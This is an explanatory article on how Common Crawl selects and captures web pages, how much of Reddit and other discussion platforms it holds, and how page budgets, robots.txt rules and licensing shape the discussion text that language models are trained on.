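# How much of Reddit and other online discussion Common Crawl holds, and whose voices language models learn from

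## Common Crawl, discussion platforms and what coverage means

Common Crawl is a US non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. The name also refers to its archive, which goes back to 2008 and has been a main source of training text for language models since about 2019. Much of what people write publicly online is in reply to one another, on Reddit, in forums and under blog posts, and the archive holds only a small part of it. Researchers can measure that part, within limits, but it is harder to determine whether the missing text changes whose opinions and ways of speaking a model learns.

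### The archive

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google, which had bought his earlier company in 2003. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) recounts his fear that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". A free crawl would let small companies and academics work with the web at a similar scale. For most of Common Crawl's history its users were mainly researchers, and it had one employee around 2020, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. According to Common Crawl, it now has about 18 employees, and the Elbaz family's foundation is still its main funder.

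Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly once a month. The July 2026 crawl ran from July 7 to July 25 and contains 2.14 billion pages, or 364 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Crawls have shrunk a little, from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025 to 2.16 billion in October 2026, by Common Crawl's count. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, with 0.7 billion of the addresses new to the archive. That averages about 65 pages per domain, so a crawl can hold a small site whole but only a sample of a large one. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes the dataset as "a sample of the web".

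A capture is a stored copy of one page, fetched at one time. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by the project's main crawl engineer, shows an example from a Norwegian university server. The record contains the page's address, the time of the fetch to the second, the server's network address and the technical headers of its reply, followed by the page's HTML code. The crawler does not store images or style sheets. It cut pages off at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 mebibytes since then. Common Crawl also converts the HTML to plain text, which still includes menus and footers.

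Page totals overstate the amount of writing. In early 2023 the archive held 240 billion captures of only 70 billion distinct addresses, because the crawler returns to many pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that 58 percent of the captures in the 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 had at least 500 characters of main text.

A capture can also contain less than the page a reader sees. On many modern sites, the server first sends a bare frame, and the reader's browser then runs scripts that request the rest. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh pointed out on Common Crawl's mailing list, in reply to Allison (2025) in *CC as % of the web?*, that the crawler stores the first response, while the finished page may depend on dozens of further requests. Comments loaded by those requests are missing from the capture.

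### What pretraining does with it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The developer splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts, as well as the opinions and turns of phrase that recur in the text. Later stages turn the model into an assistant by training it on tasks rather than documents, a distinction Hall (2026) draws in *There is no posttraining data commons*.

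Common Crawl became the standard source of such documents after Google built C4, a filtered dataset, from a single crawl in 2019. Baack notes that more than 80 percent of the tokens OpenAI assembled for GPT-3 came from the archive. Hall gives a share of about 60 percent, which fits the mix of text used in training, since OpenAI repeated its smaller sources more often. A Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of the archive.

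Baack writes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, and that almost everyone else who discloses their training data appears to use Common Crawl. This was still the case in October 2026, when Hall wrote that open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron take the vast majority of their pretraining text from Common Crawl. A gap in Common Crawl is therefore likely to become a gap in an open model unless its developers fill it. The consequences for the big proprietary models are much harder to trace because their makers publish little about what they collect.

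### What a logged-out visitor can read

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never logs in to a site or sends cookies, as the organisation's chief technology officer, Greg Lindahl, explained in reply to Nayak's *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (2025). It receives roughly what a first-time visitor would get with scripts switched off. How much conversation that includes depends on how a platform arranges its pages.

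Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that each cover one topic and that users create and moderate. A user starts a discussion by posting a link, picture or text, and others comment beneath it. Comments can reply to the post or to other comments, so the discussion branches like a tree. The post and its comments share one web page, called a thread, but each comment also has its own address, which opens the thread at that branch. Long threads show only some of the comments at first, with links that load the rest.

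Reddit has far more comments than posts. From late January to late July 2008, the period studied in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), the site gained 1.1 million posts and 3.1 million comments. Reddit had only recently let users create subreddits when that period began. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) counted 36.1 million new posts and 253.6 million new comments in January 2023 alone, or seven comments per post, spread over 336,949 subreddits. A crawl of today's size would need about one in sixty of its pages to hold each of that month's threads just once.

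Traditional forums usually split a long thread into numbered pages, oldest messages first, and many let anyone read them. A crawler that takes only the first page gets the opening question and the earliest replies. Blogs tend to put readers' comments on the same page as the article, but some load them by script from an outside service, and then the crawler captures only the article. Facebook and similar networks show much of their members' writing only to people with accounts. Facebook has also long blocked CCBot, according to Baack, so the crawler can't collect even its public pages.

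The usual instrument for such a block is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website in which the owner lists the pages that crawlers may or may not fetch. Two lines are enough to shut out Common Crawl:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for every address on the site. An asterisk in place of a name covers all crawlers that have no rules of their own. Owners can also close off individual sections. Nagel's slides show the file of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, which allows most crawlers to fetch articles but disallows the addresses of comment threads. An archive built under those rules includes the journalists' articles but not the readers' comments.

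Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but Lindahl says CCBot always complies. A site owner who bars CCBot to keep text from model developers also keeps it from Common Crawl's other users. Reddit has used robots.txt to bar crawlers in general since 2024.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a platform's public text that the archive holds. The figure is hard to interpret unless we know what was counted. For example, suppose a Reddit post of 150 words draws 500 comments. CCBot fetches the thread once, and the page displays 200 of the comments, which average 45 words. The other 300, which average 20 words, load only when a reader clicks a link for more.

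| What one counts | Public | In the capture | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread pages | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Pages, including each comment's own address | 501 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Posts | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Comments | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Words | 15,150 | 9,150 | 60% |

All five figures are correct. The share of words is higher than the share of comments only because the displayed comments are longer in this example. The share of posts can be very misleading for a whole subreddit. If the crawler fetches nine other threads with two comments each but misses the long one, the archive holds 90 percent of the posts and 3.5 percent of the comments.

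The proportions in the example are plausible. For *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026), researchers collected threads that mentioned Venezuela from the subreddit r/worldnews without logging in. Reddit's counters showed 98,866 comments on those threads, and the researchers obtained 36,244, or 36.7 percent. Some of the missing comments had been deleted, and others were behind "more" placeholders or were left out of the shortened responses that Reddit sends for large threads. The researchers used Reddit's public data feeds, so the rate for captured web pages could be higher or lower.

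The count also depends on when a page was captured. A capture made an hour after the post went up might include 30 comments, and the other 470 would enter the archive only if a later crawl fetched the page again. Counting only the latest crawl can miss pages the archive already holds. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, so an old thread may be absent from this month's crawl but present in an earlier one. Adding up all crawls would count many pages more than once, because about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared before, so a sound count should include each page, or preferably each comment, only once.

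The bottom of the fraction is the total amount of public text, which nobody knows for the web as a whole. Behrendt (2022) asked the mailing list for a rough figure in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, and Thompson replied that the question has no answer. Servers generate many pages on the spot, depending on the visitor's location, cookies or the time of day, and there is no limit to how many they could generate. Asked again three years later, Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", and Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, called the web "fractally infinite".

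Engineers at Common Crawl publish a "coverage" figure that is easy to misread. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) treat each crawl as a draw from an urn. They assume that each crawl draws a fraction *c* of the items, and that a fraction *α* of the urn's contents survives until the next crawl while new items replace the rest. The share of one crawl that appears again *t* crawls later is then *c* × *α*^*t*, so they can estimate *c* from the overlaps between crawls, without outside knowledge of the web. For domains, they estimate *c* at about 0.78. But the urn contains only what the crawler might draw, and a domain counts as drawn whether the crawl took one page from it or a million. Reddit could therefore count as fully covered even if the crawl missed nearly all its comments.

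Coverage is easier to measure for a single platform, because it has a finite number of public posts and sometimes a list of them. Some sites publish a sitemap, a file of their page addresses, and Common Crawl suggests dividing by the number of addresses in it where the sitemap is accurate. Reddit has a better source in Pushshift, a research archive that collected nearly all its posts and comments and was open to the public until 2023. Pushshift is still somewhat incomplete. *Digital Gatekeepers* notes that it may lack posts that Reddit marked as spam, text that users or moderators removed before collection, and subreddits under quarantine.

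Coverage of the archive is still not the same as presence in a model's training text. Between the two, a person's words can drop out or come back at four points:

1. The site forbids crawling, through robots.txt or a login wall.
2. The site permits crawling, but the crawler does not pick the page, for instance because the domain has used up its budget of pages.
3. The crawler captures the page, and a quality filter (a rule or a classifier that decides which captures enter a training dataset) removes it.
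4. A dataset builder adds the text from another source, such as a copy of Pushshift.

Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. The page can still come from another source, so a model may have been trained on millions of Reddit comments, none of which are in Common Crawl. Other threads are in Common Crawl but are missing from every dataset built from it.

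## How the crawler chooses pages, and the limits this sets

Common Crawl finds most pages through links. According to Nagel's slides from early 2023, an average monthly crawl of 3 billion pages contained over 500 billion links to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler has to skip most of those addresses, and how it chooses the rest determines how far it gets into a forum or social platform. Common Crawl's engineers have described the method in release notes, slides and mailing-list replies, but the latest public figures for its limits on each site date from 2022.

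### Breadth-first crawling

Breadth-first crawling is the simplest systematic way to explore a site. The crawler works through a queue of addresses:

1. It puts the homepage in the queue.
2. It fetches the page at the front of the queue.
3. It adds that page's links to the back of the queue, leaving out any it has already seen.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty or it reaches a limit.

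The crawler adds new links to the back of its queue, so it fetches every page one link from the homepage before any page two links away. A depth limit stops it from fetching pages more than a set number of links from the homepage.

A hypothetical gardening forum has 10,000 threads, each one page long. Its homepage links to five boards of 2,000 threads each. Each board lists its threads 20 to a page, starting with those that have the newest replies, across 100 pages joined by "next" links.

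| Links from the homepage | New pages fetched | Threads fetched so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (the homepage) | 0 |
| 1 | 5 (first page of each board) | 0 |
| 2 | 105 (100 threads, 5 board pages) | 100 |
| 3 | 105 | 200 |
| 4 | 105 | 300 |
| 5 | 105 | 400 |
| 6 | 105 | 500 |

With a limit of four links from the homepage, the crawler fetches 321 pages and gets 3 percent of the threads. Raising the limit to six brings that to 5 percent. The last threads on each board are 101 links from the homepage, so no practical limit would reach them. The sample is also skewed, since it contains only threads with recent replies.

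Real forums often have shortcuts that let a crawler reach old threads in fewer steps. Some link to the last page of each board, and some publish a sitemap. A blog post elsewhere may also link straight to a ten-year-old thread. The 3 percent therefore depends on this forum's layout and would be much higher for some others.

### How Common Crawl uses it

Common Crawl makes each month's list of pages from a database of addresses it already knows, ranked by a score. People often describe it as a breadth-first crawler, but that was true of only one part of its process and apparently no longer is. Paris and colleagues cite the German Academic Web as a real breadth-first archive. It starts each round from the same 150 or so university and research homepages and follows links outward.

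The confusion probably comes from the side crawl, a smaller crawl that looks for new addresses to put in the database. Announcing the July 2017 crawl, Sebastian Nagel reported 300 million new addresses within four links of 50 million homepages, and another 250 million from sitemaps. The whole crawl had 2.89 billion pages. In March 2019, Common Crawl described "a breadth-first side crawl" that went up to six links from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains. The limit was three links that April, four in May and six again in June. On the gardening forum, the side crawl would reach 200 threads under April's limit and 500 under June's.

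By 2023 the side crawl had become what Nagel calls a "shallow, priority-first crawl". A priority-first crawler fetches the address with the highest score next, however many links away it is. This crawl started from the homepages of 40 million hosts and domains and ran nine cycles in one day. Each cycle fetched a batch of pages and collected links for the next, so the ninth could fetch pages at most eight links below a homepage. On the gardening forum, those pages would list 800 threads, if every "next" link scored high enough to be included in a batch.

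The main crawl draws on a database called CrawlDB, which held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, according to Baack. Nagel lists three sources of addresses for it:

- about 4 billion links sampled from the previous crawl
- about 1.5 billion new links from the side crawl
- about 4 billion addresses sampled from 20 million sitemaps

The software then selected about 4 billion addresses to fetch and retrieved about 3 billion pages. The other requests failed because a page had moved or disappeared, robots.txt forbade access, the network failed, or one of Common Crawl's cheap rented machines shut down. The software also dropped some addresses from the list.

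Common Crawl runs this process on Nutch, an open-source crawler that normally adds the links it finds to its database after every round of fetching. Common Crawl skips that step in the main crawl, so if the crawler fetches a board page in the middle of the month, it doesn't follow links to new threads. A later crawl can capture those threads, but only if the sampling adds them to the database. Discussions that get most of their replies in a day or two are therefore likely to be over before the crawler arrives, but the capture can then include the whole conversation.

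Some training datasets include older crawls, for which Common Crawl chose pages differently. From 2008 to 2012 it used its own crawler and ranked pages by Google's PageRank measure. In 2013 the search engine blekko began donating its rankings and other data on 140 million websites and 22 billion pages, so Common Crawl hardly had to search for addresses. Those donations dwindled, and since 2017 it has relied on a different score, harmonic centrality.

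### Harmonic centrality

Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to all other sites, counting in links. For a site *v*, it is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u,v)

where the sum runs over every other site *u*, and d(u,v) is the smallest number of links that lead from *u* to *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score. A site two links away adds 1/2, a site three links away adds 1/3, and a site with no path to *v* adds nothing. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* writes the distance the other way round, as d(v,u), but Baack's account makes clear that incoming links are the ones that count.

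Suppose the web consists of four sites: a newspaper, a forum, a blog and a local club. There are four links between them:

```
blog      -> newspaper
club      -> newspaper
newspaper -> forum
forum     -> blog
```

| Site | Distance from newspaper | From forum | From blog | From club | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Forum | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 |
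| Blog | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 |
| Club | no path | no path | no path | – | 0 |

The forum and the blog each have one incoming link, but the forum scores higher because its link comes from the newspaper, which is closer to the other sites. The club scores zero because no site links to it. It links to the newspaper, but outgoing links don't raise a site's own score. A single link from the newspaper would raise the club's score from 0 to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, the same as the blog's.

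Common Crawl does this calculation for all of the web it knows about. By its count, the graph it built from the crawls of June to August 2026 has 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion links between them. Common Crawl also calculates PageRank, but prefers to guide the crawler with harmonic centrality because spammers find it harder to manipulate. A site's PageRank depends on the PageRank of the sites that link to it, so spam sites can raise one another's scores by linking to each other.

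The same trick achieves less with harmonic centrality. If half of those 119.7 million domains could reach a site in exactly four links, the site would score roughly 15 million. A spammer who linked 1,000 new domains to a target site would add only 1,000 to its score. A link from a well-connected site would add far more but is harder to get. An honest forum likewise gains less from a thousand links from obscure hobby sites than from one link from a site that half the web can reach.

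### From rank to budget

Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality and uses the rank to give each one a budget, a maximum number of pages. It also limits individual hosts. A host is one server name, such as old.reddit.com, while a domain, such as reddit.com, groups all its hosts. Nagel's slides give the limits for 2022:

| Limit | Top domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or not seen before |
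|---|---|---|
| Pages per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Pages per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between the two groups, the limits fall on a logarithmic scale. Nagel doesn't give the formula, but if the limit shrank by the same factor each time the rank number doubled, from 35 million pages at rank 1 to 1,000 at rank 64 million, a domain ranked 8,000th would have a limit of about 187,000 pages. *ClueWeb22* (2022), which compares Common Crawl with another large web collection, gives a top limit of 25 million pages per domain from summer 2021. Common Crawl seems to have raised this top limit by 10 million pages within about a year, while the host limit stayed at 150,000.

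Few domains can come near the top limit of 35 million pages, since 62 domains at that limit would fill the October 2026 crawl. A domain gets fewer pages than its limit if the crawler has few addresses for it or ranks them too low. Rank also affects discovery, because the crawler always samples the sitemaps and homepages of the top domains but only sometimes samples those of lower-ranked ones.

To choose pages within a domain, the software passes the domain's harmonic centrality score down to individual pages rather than calculating harmonic centrality for each one. It does this either by counting the links to each page or by a method called OPIC (online page importance computation), in which each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to.

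OPIC puts deep threads at a disadvantage even without a depth limit. If the gardening forum's homepage has a score of 1, each of the five boards receives 0.2. A board's first page has 21 links, to 20 threads and the next page, so each receives about 0.0095. Threads listed on the second page get a twenty-first of that, or about 0.00045, and the score drops by the same factor with every further page. This example ignores menus and links from other sites, which would raise some threads' scores. But a thread with no links from elsewhere will usually rank far below the forum's front pages.

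Two adjustments keep the crawler from fetching the same top-scoring pages every month. The software adds a random value to each page's score, so that lower-scoring pages are sometimes included. Baack explains that it also gives a higher score to addresses that are new or that the crawler hasn't visited in a while, and that there is no fixed minimum score. The cut-off depends on how many pages Common Crawl wants that month.

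After fetching a page, the crawler must wait before fetching it again, and the wait is longer for pages that score low or seldom change. This makes sense for a finished thread, but a low-scoring thread that revives after a quiet year could go a long time without a second visit. Because of the randomness and the waiting periods, successive crawls fetch partly different pages. If the gardening forum were in the lowest group, the crawler could fetch at most 800 of its pages, or about 8 percent, in each crawl. In twelve crawls it could fetch at most 9,600 different pages, though in practice repeats would lower the total.

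### One host or many

Politeness sets another limit. Nagel reports that in 2023 the crawler waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so as not to overload it, and waited longer if the host returned errors. It fetched pages over 14 days. The most it could request from one host was therefore

14 days × 86,400 seconds per day ÷ 5 seconds = 241,920 requests

Some requests return redirects or errors instead of pages. Nagel found that pages on .com sites took about a second to arrive on average. If the five-second wait starts only after the previous page arrives, the ceiling drops to about 200,000. Either way, the ceiling is above the limit of 150,000 pages per host, which the crawler could reach in under nine days. Common Crawl could raise that limit by about 60 percent before it had to crawl faster or for longer.

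The host limit explains why the crawler can take a much larger share of some platforms than of others. Two invented examples illustrate this, both top-ranked platforms with 10 million public pages. The first is a discussion site that keeps all its threads on one host, so the crawler can take at most 150,000 of them, or 1.5 percent. The second is a blogging service that gives each of its 200,000 users a subdomain with 50 pages. Each blog is far below the host limit, and the whole service is below the limits of 500,000 subdomains and 35 million pages, so the rules would let the crawler take all of it. The five-second wait would not prevent this, since it applies to each host separately and the crawler can visit thousands of blogs at once.

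A platform would need at least 234 hosts to use a budget of 35 million pages. Reddit resembles the discussion site because it serves its threads from a few hosts, such as www.reddit.com and old.reddit.com. WordPress.com and Google's Blogspot resemble the blogging service, but they have more subdomains than the limit allows. In 2021 Common Crawl knew of 5.9 million subdomains of WordPress.com and 5.2 million of Blogspot. A single crawl could include at most 500,000 of each platform's subdomains, or 8 to 10 percent, and would average 70 pages per subdomain if it included that many.

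These limits don't depend on how much people value a platform, and a high rank doesn't offset them. In the mailing-list thread Behrendt started, Nagel recalled discussing with Gil Elbaz whether it was worth crawling "a few 100k pages" from YouTube at all. He called that "a ridiculously small fraction of the site's content", and the captures don't include the videos. They dropped the question because one could find reasons to leave out many other sites too. Common Crawl warns beside its list of the most-captured domains that highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented", because the crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

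### Changes since 2022

Common Crawl does not appear to have published newer values for its domain and host limits. In July 2026, Paris and colleagues described "host budgets", centrality thresholds and rules for deleting addresses as "static operator knobs", but gave no numbers. Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists changes to record identifiers, file compression and statistics, but does not mention the limits. Crawls have shrunk from 3 billion pages when Nagel gave his talk to about 2.1 billion now, so Common Crawl may well have lowered some of the limits.

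Common Crawl announced in 2024 that it now rebuilds its web graph after every crawl instead of every third one, so the ranks are more up to date than they were in 2022. The crawling period still varies. The August 2026 crawl took 14 days, according to Common Crawl's announcement, but July's took 19. If the five-second wait still applies, July's ceiling was 328,320 requests per host. Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) presents a dataset with one row for each host in each crawl, which lets outsiders look up how many pages the crawler took from a host. They can infer a limit if many large hosts stop at the same number.

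Harmonic centrality still guides which hosts the crawler visits and how deeply it crawls them, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), written from inside Common Crawl in October 2026.

### The case for breadth, and whom it leaves out

Common Crawl's staff cite spam as one reason for covering many sites rather than crawling fewer sites deeply. In October 2017, the crawler fetched 56 million pages from a cluster of linked spam sites, 1.5 percent of that month's crawl. Links pointed to about 2.5 billion more subdomains in the cluster. For each new subdomain, the crawler must look up the server's network address and fetch its robots.txt before it fetches any pages, so such clusters consume a lot of resources. Nagel responded by blocking the worst clusters and limiting the number of subdomains per domain, a limit that also restricts WordPress.com and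 Blogspot.

Ordinary websites can also use up a whole crawl. Nagel notes that a single site's sitemap files may list up to 2.5 billion addresses, more than an entire crawl today. The director told Baack in 2023 that crawling ten times as many pages would lower the quality, because "you're going to get more junk". Rich Skrenta wrote in reply to Allison in 2025 that Common Crawl would like to go deeper, but that aggressive crawling easily falls into "endless pools of unhelpful content". Money also limits the crawl, and in 2023 the fetching ran on just 20 small rented servers. Many of Common Crawl's users want to compare millions of sites, so a few pages from each are more useful to them than a complete copy of one forum.

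Baack interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each, and read mailing-list discussions going back to 2011. He argues that the automated search for pages makes Common Crawl less likely to include content from "digitally marginalized communities". The local club in the four-site example shows how this can happen. A community may write a great deal and link to the rest of the web, but if central sites don't link back, it gets a low rank and a small budget. Critics have made the same complaint about Google's PageRank. Baack suggests that Common Crawl rely less on automation and let a wider group of people help decide which parts of the web matter.

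The argument is plausible, but Baack did not measure which communities are missing or by how much. Bias also comes from sources other than links. Nagel points out that the crawler runs in Virginia and asks for pages in American English, so multilingual sites often send it their English version. The crawler also favours servers that answer quickly. In his figures, a page from a .com site took about 1.0 second on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for a page from Vietnam. English accounted for 46.6 percent of captured pages in 2022, up from 44.0 percent in 2018.

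There is better evidence that the crawler finds sites but doesn't go far into them. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler built at IBM that searches for sites about mathematics and then explores them in depth. Of 1,000 addresses it had crawled, 632 were in no Common Crawl release. For 599 of those, Common Crawl had other pages from the same host, and the remaining 33 were on hosts it had never captured. Pages were missing even from cs.cmu.edu, Carnegie Mellon University's computer science site, though the archive has 2.5 million addresses from it.

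The figures may exaggerate the gap a little, because the comparison matched exact addresses and would miss a page that Common Crawl had stored under a slightly different one. Garg and colleagues also left out social media platforms whose terms forbid scraping. The sites they studied were mostly about mathematics, so the 63 percent figure can't be applied to forums. But a forum with thousands of threads below its front pages has the same problem of depth, possibly a worse one.

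Ostendorff tested whether ranking hosts by harmonic centrality leads the crawler to better text, meaning pages that score highly with a classifier (a program trained to recognise useful training text). In one simulation, the crawler could fetch 10 percent of the pages in a sample. It collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages when it took hosts in order of centrality as when it took them in random order, depending on the classifier. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) from 422 to 223.

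The second finding supports Baack, since many of those endings belong to individual countries. But the simulated crawler took every page from each host, starting at the top of the ranking, whereas the real one takes pages from more than 30 million domains. The budgets that keep it from going deep into a big platform also leave room for small sites. A forum in the lowest group still gets up to 800 pages per crawl, which may be all of a small forum. Crawling many sites therefore helps small communities with their own websites, provided the crawler finds them, but hurts communities that gather on one large host.

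The first finding weakens the director's argument that pages further down the ranking are mostly junk. It doesn't refute that claim, because Ostendorff used pages that Common Crawl had already selected, after avoiding much of the spam. His figures for the real crawl of February and March 2024 also weaken the argument. Across 5.65 million hosts, the share of known pages that the crawler fetched had almost no relation to the share of good text on the host (correlation −0.08). On most hosts, the crawler had fetched nearly all the addresses it knew, though this doesn't count threads it never discovered. Ostendorff estimates that it left out 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it knew, half of them on hosts where it had fetched less than a fifth of known pages. The estimate assumes that the skipped pages were as good as the fetched ones.

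Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host, then more from the hosts whose pages score well. In his simulations, this yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as taking the same number from every host. He warns that it could reduce the share of languages, regions and kinds of content that the classifiers score poorly. A forum full of good but informal conversation might lose pages. Nobody has an independent standard for deciding which pages a general archive should hold. Greg Lindahl told the mailing list in 2022 that he had once tried to measure how well blekko's crawler chose its pages, "without any success". Nagel compared Common Crawl's ranks with other public rankings and felt unable to say which were better.

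Common Crawl has taken steps to include sites it would miss by following links alone. In July 2019 it added 2 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages, and it now asks volunteers for links to sites in such languages, which it adds to its seed crawl. This is close to what Baack recommended. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, writes that the dataset should represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture", but the work he describes concerns languages, so it would not help an English-language forum with few incoming links.

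## Access rules and licences that keep the crawler out

Page budgets only matter on sites that allow the crawler, and Reddit has told crawlers in general to stay out since about June 25, 2024. Reddit sells access to its users' discussions to Google and OpenAI, and a free archive of the same text would undercut that business. Other sites also keep out CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, through robots.txt, logins or software that blocks bots.

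### Reddit's rule of June 2024

*Reddit puts AI scrapers on notice* quotes a Reddit spokesperson, who told Engadget that anyone using an automated agent on the site, "regardless of what type of company you are", must follow Reddit's terms and talk to Reddit first. Willison (2024) dated the new robots.txt file to around June 25 in *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now*. The file's two lines closed the whole site to all crawlers, including CCBot, which they did not name.

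Reddit used to be more open. Manton Reece runs Micro.blog, a small blogging service that checks robots.txt before saving copies of pages its users bookmark. In July, Reece (2024) noticed that it could no longer save Reddit pages.

Reddit apparently gives Google a different robots.txt file. When Willison checked the file with a Google testing tool, which makes requests from Google's network, the tool seemed to receive another version. The file a researcher sees in a browser is therefore weak evidence of what a particular crawler may do. Common Crawl's archive includes dated copies of robots.txt files as CCBot received them, which are better evidence for CCBot.

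Reddit promised in 2024 that researchers and organisations such as the Internet Archive would keep access for non-commercial use when it blocked automated scraping, according to *Reddit to update web standard to block automated website scraping*, a news report in the Cyprus Mail (2024). Common Crawl only partly fits this exception, because companies also train commercial models on its archive.

Reddit narrowed the exception in August 2025, when it decided to stop the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from copying anything but Reddit's homepage. The Wayback Machine is a public collection of old versions of web pages, and it would no longer be allowed to copy threads, comments or user profiles. A year earlier, 9to5Mac pointed out, Reddit had named the Internet Archive as a "good faith" actor. Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its data from the Wayback Machine, according to a report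 in The Verge that Willison (2025) quotes in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*. That reason applies even more strongly to Common Crawl, which publishes its archive for bulk download.

Reddit has licensed its content for display in Google's search results and for use in AI tools from Google and OpenAI. TechSpot puts the Google deal at $60 million. In July 2024, Willison called that figure a rumour and thought the deal had probably led to Reddit's new robots.txt, though this had not been confirmed. TechSpot reported that by then Reddit posts were missing from every search engine except Google.

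### What a block leaves in place

A robots.txt rule applies only to future crawling. It doesn't delete pages Common Crawl has already captured, and anyone can still build a dataset from them. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) measured how much of FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset that the company Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl for educational value, comes from pages since closed to the crawler. They sampled 25,000 page addresses from each release since 2015. More than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, from the sampled pages.

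The Reddit text in open datasets therefore gets older each month. By December 2026, the newest thread that CCBot could have fetched under Reddit's rules was more than 29 months old. A model trained on such a dataset can learn about the events of 2025 from news sites, but not from Reddit users' arguments about them, unless its developers get Reddit text elsewhere.

Reddit's share of the text also shrinks as developers add newer crawls. Suppose one page in 1,000 came from Reddit in each of ten crawls before the block, and none did in ten equally large crawls after it. Reddit's share of all 20 crawls would be one page in 2,000, and all the Reddit pages would predate the block.

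Old captures can also contain comments that people have since deleted. If a user wrote about an illness in 2021 and removed the comment in 2023, a capture from 2022 still has it. Blocking CCBot in 2024 doesn't remove that capture, and Common Crawl and its critics disagree about whether it removes pages on request.

In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had told news publishers it was removing their articles, but that its files still contained them. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the file format was not meant to allow deletion. Reisner also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website showed no captures for some publishers whose pages were still in the files. Common Crawl denied that it had lied to publishers.

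Deleting one publisher's pages is technically difficult because each archive file mixes pages from many sites, so a great many files have to be rewritten. Even a complete deletion would not remove the copies and filtered datasets that other people have already downloaded. If Reisner is right about the search tool, a researcher who uses it to measure coverage could count zero captures for a site whose pages are still in the archive.

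### Other discussion platforms

A login is a firmer barrier than robots.txt, since CCBot never signs in. The main discussion platforms differ in how much they show to a visitor without an account:

| Platform | Readable without an account | Barrier for CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Some public pages | Login for most content; robots.txt also bars CCBot, according to Baack |
| X | Single posts, but few of the replies | Login for most conversations |
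| Discord | Almost nothing | Login |
| Quora | Some answers | Login prompts; otherwise depends on robots.txt |
| Stack Exchange | Questions, answers and comments | No login; depends on robots.txt and bot-blocking software |
| Independent forums | Often whole threads | Varies with the owner and the hosting company |

Even when a site's pages are public, its owner can change robots.txt between crawls. Checking whether CCBot was allowed to fetch Stack Exchange or Quora in a given month therefore requires a copy of that site's robots.txt from that month.

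### How much text the rules cover

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, audited such rules on the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three datasets made from Common Crawl. The audit covered the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each dataset (3,950 in all, because the lists overlap) and a random sample of 10,000 domains that occur in all three. The researchers used the Wayback Machine to trace each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024, two months before Reddit's change.

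They counted a token as restricted if its domain completely blocked a crawler from at least one of several organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl.

| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains in the three datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Domains that supply the most tokens | under 3% | 20–33% |

These figures overstate the effect on Common Crawl, because a site that barred only OpenAI counts as restricted even though CCBot could still fetch it. The largest domains in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of their tokens, CCBot from 13.3 percent and the Internet Archive's crawler from 3.2 percent. Longpre and colleagues found that news sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the restrictions, and they expected crawls that obey robots.txt to shift towards the websites of shops and organisations.

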